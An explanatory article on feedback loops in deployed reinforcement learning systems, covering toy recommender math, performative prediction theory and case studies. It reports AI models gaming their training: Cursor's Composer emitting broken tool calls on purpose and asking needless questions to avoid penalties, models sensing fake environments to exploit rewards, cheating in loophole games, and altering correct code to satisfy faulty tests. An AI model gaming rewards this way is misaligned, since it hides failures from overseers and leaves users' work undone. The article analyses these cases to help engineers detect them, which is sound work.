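# Self-reinforcing feedback loops in deployed reinforcement learning systems

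## How a deployed policy shapes the states it sees

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers showed that the method worked on games, and engineers have since applied it, or proposed applying it, to video recommendation, power grids and self-driving cars. Once such a system is in use, its actions change the people, markets or machines around it, and those changes feed back into its inputs and training data, forming a feedback loop. In some loops, a small shift in the system's behavior causes a reaction that pushes the behavior further in the same direction.

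### A feed with two kinds of video

In a toy video app, the feed holds only two categories of video, A and B, and picks the next video whenever one ends or the user swipes it away. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) explains reinforcement learning terms with a similar app. The *state* is the information available to the system when it chooses, here the category of the last video the user watched to the end. The *action* is the category it shows next. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, say 1 if the user finishes the video and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state, often with some randomness. A neural network stores the policy in numerical parameters called weights, which training adjusts.

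Now suppose that the user likes both categories equally and finishes half of the videos shown from each. An even policy shows A and B with equal probability. A leaning policy shows A 90 percent of the time when the user last finished an A, and 30 percent of the time when the user last finished a B. If the last finished video is initially equally likely to be an A or a B, the probability that it is an A stays at 50 percent under the even policy. Under the leaning policy, that probability rises to 55 percent after one video and 59 percent after two, and settles at 75 percent, even though the user's taste has not changed. The shift does not show up in the reward, since both policies earn an average of half a point per video.

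What did change is the *state distribution*: how often each state occurs while a given policy is running. The technical literature also calls it the occupancy measure, and usually counts pairs of state and action. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, uses this form:

$$d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h \Pr[s_h = s,\ a_h = a]$$

In words: for every step h, take the probability that the system is in state s and chooses action a. Weight each step by γ^h, where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later steps count for less. Add everything up and multiply by (1 − γ), so that the values for all pairs sum to one. With γ = 0.9 the first step has weight 0.1, the next 0.09, the one after that 0.081. The two feeds then come out like this:

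| State and action | Even policy | Leaning policy |
|---|---|---|
| Last finished A, show A | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Last finished A, show B | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Last finished B, show A | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Last finished B, show B | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Comparing figures across papers requires checking for the factor (1 − γ). *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) omits it, so its values sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

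### Why a classifier usually escapes this

A deployed policy's actions affect which states it sees next. Most statistical learning methods assume that examples come independently from one fixed distribution, as when a program sorts photographs into cats and dogs and a mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) points out that a learned policy violates this assumption, and tests its remedy on programs that learn to steer a car in a racing game by copying an expert. The program's steering determines which view of the track comes next, so one early mistake can take the car onto a part of the verge that the expert never visited, where the program has no expert example to copy.

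Which case applies depends on where the system's output goes, not only on the algorithm. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) treats ordinary prediction as reinforcement learning with a one-step horizon and accuracy as the reward. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses a lending example to show how a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. When a lender's model rates an applicant as risky, the lender charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The research field that studies such cases is called performative prediction, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes its subject as a shift in the data in response to a model's deployment.

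According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026), recommenders trained by reinforcement learning proper remain largely experimental. The typical production recommender predicts engagement, ranks items by that prediction and learns from its logs. It still picks an action in each state, and its picks affect the next state, so it has a policy in the sense relevant to feedback loops.

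### Three kinds of feedback

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports, documents in which designers keep an updated record of what a system optimises and how its behaviour changes in use. They classify feedback by the path it takes. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2022) illustrates each type with a thermostat.

In *control feedback*, the state affects the action. The thermostat reads the temperature and switches the furnace on or off. Its rule stays the same, but its actions change with the room's temperature. In the feed, the leaning policy becomes more likely to serve an A after the user finishes one.

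In *behaviour feedback*, data changes the policy. For example, a smart thermostat analyses months of past readings and then heats more aggressively in winter. Similarly, retraining a recommendation feed on last week's viewing logs changes the rule it uses to choose what to show.

*Exogenous feedback* is a shift in the domain itself. The people in the house start dressing differently, other appliances draw more power, and both affect the temperature that the thermostat measures. A news recommender tuned for clicks gives editors a reason to write clickbait headlines, which changes the supply of articles that its designers had treated as fixed. Exogenous feedback is the hardest of these to plan for because the reward function has no term for it. Gilbert and colleagues accept that a system with rich enough observations and a long enough horizon could in principle account for such shifts, but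 doubt that this is possible in practice.

In textbook reinforcement learning, the policy affects which states occur, but the rules of the environment are fixed, so the same action in the same state always has the same reward and the same odds of leading to each next state. In the toy feed, for example, the user finished half of all videos whatever the policy did. Mandal and colleagues drop this assumption. In their framework, deploying a policy π produces an environment M(π) with its own transition probabilities and rewards, as when a recommender changes both who uses a platform and how they use it. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is optimal in the environment its own deployment produces. Another policy may still earn more in the different environment that its deployment would produce.

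### Frozen weights and retraining

For the system's operator, it is at least as useful to ask whether the loop needs the weights to change. The toy feed drifted to 75 percent without any change to its weights. In a *frozen-weight loop* like this one, the policy stays the same, but its earlier actions affect the states it sees later. Control feedback is always a frozen-weight loop, and exogenous feedback can be one.

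A chatbot with memory can start answering differently even when its weights stay fixed. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students in the United States use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging about 90 queries each. They then gave the resulting context to five language models and asked for personal advice. With a short memory profile of the user in its input, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave overly agreeable answers 45 percent more often than without any context, while GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The study covers only half of a feedback loop, because it showed that stored context changed the answers but did not track how more agreeable answers then affected the users.

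*Recalling Too Well* (2026) offers some evidence that an assistant's past behavior can affect its later behavior through memory. In some of the paper's test conversations, the assistant supported a user's misconception, and in others it pushed back. With a memory system called Zep, pushing back lowered the later rate of sycophancy on moral questions from 24.8 to 15.7 percent.

In a *retraining loop*, a policy influences the data used to update its weights. The policy decides what users see, and the log of their responses is used to train the next policy. Data are *on-policy* when the policy being trained also produced them. If a feed rarely shows a category, its on-policy data provide little information about who would like that category.

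A field experiment on a large short-video platform found a loop of this kind. For a week in spring 2022, the platform boosted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. The boost ran between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that late-night use rose 14.75 percent and total use rose 2.18 percent. Engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended, although the boost had changed only about 0.25 percent of the videos recommended to those users each day.

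They think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content and so seldom showed it to them, until the campaign generated the missing data and later updates used it. They could not look inside the model, so this is an inference, but the evidence supports it fairly well. After the campaign, recommendations shifted most towards categories related to celebrity content. They found no significant effect on live-streaming, which runs outside the short-video recommender. This counts against the idea that the celebrities had simply made people like the app more.

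A retraining loop can also be stable. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) studies language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. Each new model reproduces the mixture it was trained on, and a relatively small amount of real data in the mixture is enough to keep the sequence of models stable.

### User state and shared state

The loop also requires the policy's effects to persist, for example in *user state*, which covers what changes for one user only, such as tastes, habits and history. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy model of user state. At every step, a viewer's attention span halves, and the quality of the recommended video is added to it. Watch time is quality multiplied by attention. If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then drops to 0.5, watch time falls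 at once to 1, then gradually to 0.5 as attention declines. The first measurement after the drop shows only two-thirds of the eventual loss.

User state includes both the system's record of a user and the user's actual interests. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) separates feedback that updates the system's model of a user from feedback that alters the user's interests. An engineer can delete a user's watch history, but doing so doesn't undo changes in the user's interests.

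*Shared state* is the part of a system that all users' traffic jointly changes, such as popularity counts, training logs and the supply of content. A policy that changes shared state can affect people who never received that policy. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes an ordinary experiment with two recommendation algorithms. Users of the new algorithm engage more with recent content, and their data enter a common pool that the old algorithm also trains on. Luo and colleagues expect some of the same leakage on their platform, where the model learns from everyone's behaviour. They think it was limited, partly because each user's personal profile in the model depends most on that user's own history.

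Crossing this distinction with the previous one gives four places to look:

| | User state | Shared state |
|---|---|---|
| Weights frozen | A taste that grows with exposure; a chatbot's memory of one person | Live popularity counts; creators who switch to category A |
| Through retraining | A personal profile refitted to one user's history | Item scores and model weights fitted to everyone's logs |

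Where a loop operates affects how easily a small trial can detect it and how fully a rollback can undo it. Suppose a company gives a new policy to one user in a hundred. A loop in user state runs at full strength in each of those users, so even a small trial can reveal it. A loop in shared state runs at a fraction of its eventual strength, because the old policy still supplies most of the shared pool. Restoring last month's weights removes whatever retraining has written into them since, but it doesn't reverse changes in users' tastes or remove the logged data that the next training run will learn from.

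### Positive, negative and degenerate

A *positive feedback loop* is a cycle in which an effect strengthens its own cause. In a *negative feedback loop*, the effect weakens its cause, as when a furnace warms a room and the thermostat then switches the furnace off. Traffic forecasts can also work this way, because drivers who hear of a jam take another road, which can make the forecast wrong. *Performative Prediction* (2023) calls such forecasts self-negating. "Positive" and "negative" here do not mean good and bad. Pagan and colleagues complain that writers mix the two senses, and cite a paper that labels a loop "negative" because it increases reoffending.

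A positive feedback loop can level off instead of growing without limit. The one in the leaning feed stops at 75 percent. Whether a small deviation grows depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one pass around the loop multiplies that deviation.

Behaviour is *degenerate* when it has collapsed onto a few actions or an extreme, whether or not the designers wanted this. For example, a feed might end up showing only category A. Jiang and colleagues define the term more strictly and apply it to the user, whose interests degenerate if their distance from where they started exceeds every bound over time. Over-exposure is milder, and means showing a category far more than users' interest in it before the loop would justify.

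Many feedback loops are harmless, and some are intended. A music service, for example, personalises its recommendations by adapting to what someone plays and then learning from what that person plays next. Gilbert and colleagues compare this with predictive policing, where more patrols go to areas with more recorded arrests and then record more arrests there. The mechanism is the same in both. Pagan and colleagues found both benign and harmful loops in simulations of one recommender. In one simulation, recommendations changed only the record of what people liked. The system began by underrating a group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the loop reduced the error to roughly zero. In another, recommendations changed what people liked: users with high initial interest became more interested, those with low interest became less so, and the population polarised.

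## Finding the loop in a given system

The toy feed has two actions and one path back to the policy, so its loop is easy to spot. A production system has many actions, several data pipelines and users who react in ways its designers did not plan for. You can find its loops by starting from what the policy can change and following each change forward until it either reaches something the policy will later read or learn from, or leaves the system for good.

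### Tracing each path

1. List everything the policy can do, including things that don't look like output: showing nothing, asking a question, timing out, producing an error, handing the task to a person.
2. Follow each action forward to a later state, a reward or a training record. One action often has several such paths, and each path gets its own line.
3. Wherever software collects, filters or scores the data, work out what happens to the record when the action goes badly. Mark the places where that record can disappear.
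4. For each path, write down the delay, the sign, and whether the path runs through user state or shared state.

The delay is the time between an action and the first choice it can influence. It determines how many times an effect can go around the loop before anyone checks the monitoring charts.

A loop is positive if more of an action now leads to more of it later, and negative if it leads to less. The sign depends on the number of reversals in the path, which are links where an increase in one quantity causes a decrease in the next. An odd number makes the loop negative, and an even number, including zero, makes it positive. The thermostat's loop is negative because it has one reversal, from a warmer room to less heating, while the toy feed's loop has none and is positive.

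Step 3 is easy to skip because missing records are hard to notice. Predictive policing gathers few arrest records from streets without patrols, and an action's failures can likewise stay hidden if they never become training examples.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes an AI code editor. Its coding agent, Composer, is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trained Composer on its users' reactions. AI companies usually train coding agents in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that engineers can simulate a programmer's computer quite well, but not the programmer, and that training on live use removes the error that comes from simulating the user.

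Each cycle started with billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor's software turned these into reward signals and used the signals to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then tested the new version and deployed it if the tests showed no significant regressions. The cycle took about five hours.

The short cycle kept the data on-policy or nearly so. According to Jackson and colleagues, older data would have made training harder and raised the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helped. But a short cycle leaves people less time to notice a fault. If a team releases a new version every five hours and reviews its charts once a week, each review covers about 33 updates.

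Cursor A/B tested versions of Composer 1.5 on its traffic. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3 percent. Cursor's post gives no sample size, error margin or test length, so it is hard to tell how reliable the two smaller figures are.

Applied to Composer, the procedure gives at least these paths:

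| Action | Path back to the policy | Delay | Sign | Runs through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a file | The changed code and the user's reply become part of the next input | Within the session | Depends on the reply | User state |
| Edits a file | The user keeps the edit or complains, and the reaction becomes a reward | About five hours | Negative for bad edits, positive for good ones | Shared state |
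| Emits an invalid tool call | The pipeline discards the example | About five hours | Probably positive | Shared state |
| Asks a question instead of editing | There is no edit, so there is no penalty for a bad one | About five hours | Probably positive | Shared state |

The first row is a frozen-weight loop. The rest are retraining loops, which run through shared state because every user's reactions are used to train the same weights. Composer's problems occurred in the loops in the last two rows.

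### Broken tool calls and unneeded questions

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to emit a *tool call*, a piece of text in a fixed format that the editor's software can execute. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer received no negative reward when it emitted a broken call on a task it would probably have failed. Over successive updates it learned to do this, as Jackson and colleagues put it, on purpose. They fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

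The other failure arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it never wrote could not lower its score. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor did want it to ask questions when a request was ambiguous, rather than rush into editing. A well-designed reward would eventually have discouraged further questions, but this one never did, because of what the post calls a quirk in the reward function. Editing rates fell steeply. Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with catching the fall, and they changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. They do not publish the old or the new formula.

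An older Cursor system shows how a reward can handle inaction explicitly. Tab suggests the programmer's next change while they type, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns on average

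$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion has a higher expected reward than silence exactly when its chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. The model trained this way made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives about 1 percent more accepted suggestions, so the model had mostly cut suggestions that users didn't want. Both percentages are needed to reach that conclusion.

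### How missing evidence feeds a loop

Suppose an agent gets 800 easy tasks and 200 hard ones. It fails 10 percent of the easy tasks and 70 percent of the hard ones it attempts. On some hard tasks, it emits a broken call instead of attempting the task, which leaves it undone, and the pipeline drops the example.

| Hard tasks that end in a broken call | Examples kept | Failure rate in the kept data | Failure rate for users |
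|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 22% | 22% |
| Half | 900 | 17% | 25% |
| All | 800 | 10% | 28% |

The failure rate the engineers see halves while the rate users experience goes up. The same arithmetic applies if the agent asks needless questions and the engineers track only how many of its edits persist, so the 2.28 percent rise in persisting edits is hard to interpret without the number of edits. The drop in dissatisfied follow-ups is some evidence that users were better served, but the post doesn't report editing rates for the same test.

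Cursor calls both failures reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways that the designers did not intend. To call them positive feedback loops is an inference, and it needs an argument, because a flawed reward can attract a policy without any amplification. A simple model helps here. Consider only the hard tasks, and let q be the share on which the agent emits a broken call. Let c be the average penalty for a genuine attempt and b the penalty for a broken call. Suppose the training uses a *policy gradient*, a method that makes actions more likely after high reward and less likely after low reward. In its plainest form, with only these two actions, one update changes the log-odds of a broken call by about

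$$\Delta \log\frac{q}{1-q} \approx 2\eta\,q(1-q)(c-b)$$

where η is the size of the training step. When the pipeline discards broken calls, b is zero. Each penalty for a genuine attempt then shifts probability towards the broken call, and the shift depends on how common broken calls already are. With the same penalties, the log-odds move about nine times as fast at q = 10 percent as at q = 1 percent. Broken calls do therefore speed up their own spread, at least until they account for half of the hard tasks. Cursor's repair amounts to raising b. If a broken call costs as much as a complete failure, b is larger than c, because genuine attempts sometimes succeed, and the drift reverses.

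Real training has many more actions and usually compares each reward with an average, so the formula is only a guide to the direction. Jackson and colleagues published a chart of the editing rate but not one for broken calls, so the predicted acceleration is untested on Composer.

Better evidence comes from training runs that involved no users. When researchers train language models on mathematics problems, they set a maximum length and cut off any response that exceeds it. *DAPO* (2025) points out that penalising these responses can punish sound reasoning for being long, which adds noise to the reward. It tests leaving them out of the update instead. Other teams tried this *overlong filtering*, and several then saw more overlong responses. In the experiments of *rStar2-Agent* (2025), filtering increased the share of overlong responses. Many of these seemed to contain repeated passages, and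 without a penalty, nothing in training discouraged the model from producing them. The team went back to giving cut-off responses a negative reward, and the share then came down again after each spike. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UloRL*, also saw output length rise rapidly under filtering and decided to score overlong responses as wrong answers.

Filtering out cut-off responses doesn't always backfire. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found clear benefits with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 tokens the filtered models tended to write longer responses. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that filtering made training more stable in some stages, but that in the last stage, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the model performed better and wrote more concisely without it. A possible explanation for all these results is that a tight limit cuts off many responses whose reasoning is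 sound, so dropping them removes noise. Most responses that exceed a generous limit are rambling or repetitive, and dropping those removes the training signal that would discourage them. *Tricks or Traps?* explains its 20,000-token result in roughly this way.

Whether a record can be safely discarded depends on whether the policy can cause the condition that gets it discarded. A server outage that wipes out a random hour of data is mostly harmless because the policy can't cause it. The policy can cause invalid output, but engineers still have practical reasons to drop it. *PyVision-RL* (2026), which trains models to analyse images by writing code, filters out runs in which the code crashed or timed out, because such runs can interrupt or crash the training. Anyone who keeps a filter like this should at least count what it removes, separately for easy and hard tasks.

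Evidence can also be missing because it arrives too late. Composer got its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so that feedback would miss a bug that a programmer discovered the following week. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours in the background before a user looks at the result, which would make feedback rarer but clearer. If the training cycle stays shorter than the tasks, the data will over-represent quick tasks unless engineers reserve a place in it for feedback that hasn't arrived yet.

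### Do real users expose the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, since the model can exploit every stage from data collection to reward calculation. For example, it might split code into artificially small functions to improve its score on a complexity measure. But they argue that live training also makes cheating harder to get away with. A simulator just gives a cheating model a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, which alerts developers to each attempted hack.

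Models can cheat in simulators. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes tell when they are in a fake environment and then try tricks to get a better reward.

It is less clear that users supply the missing check. Jackson and colleagues attach the condition "If our reward truly captures what users want" to their argument, and both Composer failures violated that condition. Users whose tasks ended in a broken call were presumably annoyed, but Cursor's pipeline discarded their examples. Users who got a question instead of an edit may not have objected to any single question, and only monitoring revealed the falling edit rate.

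Monitoring can also reveal a loop in a simulator. The rStar2-Agent team noticed the rise in overlong responses because they tracked the share of responses that hit the limit. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team watched for unplanned behaviours during the model's simulated training. They saw the model start to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, or use only the terminal, and they added rewards to discourage such habits where needed. In all these cases, someone was tracking a number that wasn't part of the reward.

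Users' reactions can also mislead. GitHub at first tuned its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour a large number of short, simple suggestions, according to its article *The road to better completions*. The acceptances developers clicked were part of the problem, but their complaints exposed it and helped to prompt GitHub to add measures such as how many of the accepted characters stay in the final code. Users' approval can even reward flattery, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

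Tracing a complaint to its cause can take months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that "goblin" had become 175 percent more frequent in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52 percent more frequent, which didn't seem alarming at the time. Some months later, with GPT-5.4, a second investigation led towards the source, an optional personality called Nerdy. It accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic.

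The reward for the Nerdy personality had favoured answers that mentioned creatures such as goblins in 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI audited. During training, the habit increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions as in answers with them. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, and the model then produces it more often. Its outputs go into the examples used for later training, which makes the next model even more likely to produce the tic. OpenAI found many such examples in GPT-5.5's training data. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. For its coding tool, OpenAI had to add an instruction telling the model not to talk about goblins.

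The goblin case counts against the strong version of Cursor's argument. Users noticed something early, but they complained about tone and didn't identify a reward signal, and the loop continued into another model. Cursor's loop was probably easier to stop, because a broken tool call is easier to notice than a metaphor and Cursor could ship a repair within hours. Live users give a company more chances to learn that something is wrong, but to use those chances, the company needs a channel for complaints outside the reward and someone who traces each complaint to its source.

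### Loops that need no training

Tracing only the training data would miss the loop in the first row of Composer's table, where an agent's output becomes part of its next input. Pan and colleagues (2024) studied language models whose outputs alter the world and return as inputs. They used the term *in-context reward hacking* for cases where a model exploits flawed feedback in this setting while its weights stay fixed.

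Later work has measured several versions of this, the simplest of which involves no reward. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examines long tasks made of very easy steps. At each turn, the model looks up a number in a dictionary and adds it to a running total. The model makes mistakes more often when the conversation already contains some of its earlier ones, an effect known as self-conditioning. This is a positive feedback loop because errors lead to more errors, although the paper calls it a negative one.

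Asking the model to check its own work did not fully fix the problem, and it used up the context faster. Showing Gemma3 12B, an open model from Google, only the most recent turns improved its performance significantly, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on earlier turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises the findings across models with 4 to 32 billion parameters: self-conditioning occurs regardless of size, but disappears in *thinking mode*, when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The loop therefore depends on how the operator runs the model, and turning on thinking mode can break it.

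Cheating can also persist through memory. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text-based games with loopholes, where the researchers could automatically detect when a model used one. When models kept a memory from one game to the next, those that had cheated tended to cheat again. Telling models to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Most models also cheated more on harder games, much as Composer made broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

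The feedback can also be faulty. When *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test cases for their programs, even recent models often changed correct code to satisfy the bad tests. Training on such faulty feedback helped with some of these behaviours but did not remove the problem. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that when one model repeatedly revises its work and another grades it, the grade can keep rising while the true quality falls.

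Researchers have tried to fix both ends of this loop. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) improves the training of the grader. *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) has the model criticise and rewrite its instructions. In its tests on creative writing and coding, models at first exploited a flaw in their instructions 50 to 70 percent of the time, and rewriting typically reduced this vulnerability by more than 90 percent. However, letting a model edit its own instructions creates another path from output to input, which also belongs on the list.

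### A short checklist

Gilbert and colleagues include several of the necessary questions in their template for Reward Reports. They ask designers to state how often they retrain and why, whether they reweight, filter or discard any data, and which measures they watch but keep out of the reward. They also ask for a log of changes, and for specific events that would trigger a new review. For tracing loops, the list can be short:

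- Write down every action, including silence, questions, errors and handovers, with the reward that each one receives.
- For every filter in the pipeline, find out whether the policy can trigger it, and count what it removes at each level of task difficulty.
- Compare the delay of each path with the time it takes a person to notice a change and stop the system.
- Track the number of attempts alongside the success rate, and keep at least one measure of behaviour out of the reward.
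- List everything the policy writes that it may read again later, such as files, conversation history, memory and its own instructions.

Some patterns suggest that the list has missed a path. For example, the success rate per attempt might rise while the number of attempts falls, or the share of requests that never receive a reward might grow, especially among hard tasks. A behaviour nobody meant to encourage might become more common from one version to the next, or appear in parts of the product where it wasn't rewarded. If the same weights do worse late in a long session than in a fresh one on the same task, that points to a path through the context. If complaints increase while the reward improves, users may be reacting to something that the pipeline discards.

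## Whether a loop grows or dies out

A positive sign on a path does not mean that the loop will run away. Let x_t be a deviation from normal behaviour after t rounds, for example the extra exposure of category A in percentage points. If every round multiplies the deviation by the loop gain g, then

$$x_{t+1} = g\,x_t, \qquad x_t = g^t x_0$$

Loops with g = 1.2 and g = 0.8 are both positive. After ten rounds, the deviation in the first has grown at an accelerating rate to 6.2 times its original size, while the deviation in the second has shrunk to 0.11 times its original size.

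The leaning feed has a gain of 0.8. Let p_t be the probability that the last finished video was an A. Half of the time the user abandons the next video, which leaves p_t as it was, and otherwise the feed's choice decides:

$$p_{t+1} = 0.5\,p_t + 0.5\,[0.9\,p_t + 0.3\,(1-p_t)] = 0.15 + 0.8\,p_t$$

The feed started 25 points below its resting value of 75 percent, and the gap shrank to 20 points after one video and 16 after two. Each gap is 0.8 times the last, so the loop dies out, but it still moved the feed from 50 to 75 percent. The policy's lean added 5 points with the first video, and the loop amplified that steady push into a total shift of 25 points. In general, a push of b per round produces a total shift of b/(1 − g), where g is the gain. That is 5b at a gain of 0.8 and 20b at 0.95, so a gain just below 1 needs nearly as much care as one just above it.

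The gain compounds with each round. At Composer's pace of about 33 updates a week, a gain of only 1.05 per update would multiply a deviation by five between weekly reviews.

Negative loops, where g is negative, can also grow. The deviation changes sign every round, shrinking when g is −0.8 and growing when g is −1.2.

### Why more data does not average the error away

If a thermometer errs at random, the average of 100 readings has about a tenth of the error of one reading. This works because today's misreading has no effect on tomorrow's temperature. In a feedback loop, each error changes the source of the next data. Write e_t for the fresh random error in round t:

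$$x_{t+1} = g\,x_t + e_t$$

An error made in one round is multiplied by g in the next, by g² in the one after, and so on. With g = 0.8, old errors fade, and the spread of the accumulated error settles at about 1.7 times that of a single round. With g = 1, errors accumulate without fading. With g = 1.2, the earliest errors dominate, since an error from the first round weighs 6.2 times as much as an equal one made ten rounds later. Two copies of the same system can then end up at opposite extremes because of chance errors in the early rounds.

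Quadrupling the data per round halves each e_t but does not change g, so at g = 1.2 it only delays the same growth by about four rounds.

### When retraining settles down

For ordinary predictive models there is a theorem about the gain. *Performative Prediction* considers an operator who deploys a model with parameters θ, collects the data that result, fits the best model to them, deploys that one, and repeats. Write G(θ) for the model that comes out when θ was the one deployed. The theorem needs three quantities:

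- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models are a distance δ apart, their data distributions are at most εδ apart. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- *Smoothness*, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) changes as the parameters or the data point change.
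- *Strong convexity*, γ, is a minimum curvature. The loss must bend upwards at least as sharply as a parabola whose second derivative is γ. This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor, which happens to share the letter.

Now change the deployed model by δ. The data shift by at most εδ, so the slope of the average loss shifts by at most βεδ. In a bowl with curvature of at least γ, that moves the lowest point by at most βεδ/γ. Hence

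$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

The loop gain is at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and repeated retraining converges to the same performatively stable model from every starting point. At a ratio of 0.6, ten rounds reduce the distance to that model to at most about 0.6 percent of its initial value. An operator who can't make people less responsive can still lower the ratio by penalising large parameters, which raises γ but makes the model fit the data less closely.

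If the ratio is 1 or more, the guarantee no longer holds, but the loop doesn't necessarily diverge. Suppose deploying the model greatly changes the hour at which people watch, but the loss doesn't depend on the hour. Then ε is large and the ratio may be 10, but the real gain is zero because retraining returns the same model every time.

Relaxing the condition requires knowing more about the system, because for any β and γ there are cases with a ratio of 1 or more in which retraining never settles. The predictions can oscillate instead of growing without bound. In one counterexample from *Performative Prediction*, the outcome is always 1 when the model predicts less than one half and always 0 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates forever between predicting 1 and 0. A navigation app that sends everyone down whichever road was empty last time would alternate between roads in much the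 same way.

Curvature matters more here than in ordinary machine learning. The paper gives a case with a linear loss (γ = 0) in which retraining jumps between 1 and −1, no matter how weakly the data respond to the model. Convergence is also harder to guarantee with finite samples. The theorem for that setting requires a ratio below one half and a sample size that grows exponentially with the number of measured features, and it guarantees only that retraining gets near the stable point.

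All of this assumes an environment without memory. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains that in the basic theory, people respond to each deployed model as if it were the first they had encountered. That assumption fails for users with habits and histories, and the survey discusses "stateful" versions of the theory for such cases.

### Stable is not the same as good

*Performative Prediction* has a coin example that shows what retraining converges to. A person has a feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and the model's prediction partly fulfils itself:

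$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid X) = \tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X, \qquad \text{prediction} = \tfrac12 + \theta X$$

Retraining with squared error gives θ_{t+1} = μ + εθ_t, so the gain is exactly ε. With μ = ε = 0.2, a model fitted to data from before any deployment has θ = 0.2, and later rounds give 0.24, then 0.248, approaching 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the model predicts a 75 percent chance of the outcome for people with X = +1, which matches the actual rate.

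When each model is scored on the data it produces, θ = 1/3 has a lower average squared error than θ = 0.25 (0.183 against 0.188). It predicts 83 percent where the truth is 77 percent, but this exaggeration lowers its error by pushing people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. A person with X = −1 would not obviously choose either model. Stability means that retraining has stopped changing the model, and the lowest error after deployment may come from making people more predictable, so an operator cannot conclude from either that users are well served.

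Stability is easy to check by retraining once on data from the current deployment and seeing whether the model changes. Checking that a model is the best available is harder because, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, it requires knowing how the world would respond to every alternative.

Mandal and colleagues give a similar example for policies, with one state and two actions. If the policy chooses action *a* with probability θ, the reward is 0.5 − εθ for *a* and 0.5 + εθ for *b*. Always choosing *b* is stable, since *b* is never worse, and it yields 0.5 per step. Choosing *a* with probability 1/4 yields an average of 0.5 + ε/8, because choosing *a* some of the time raises the reward for *b*. An operator who only compares the current rewards of the two actions will not find this better policy.

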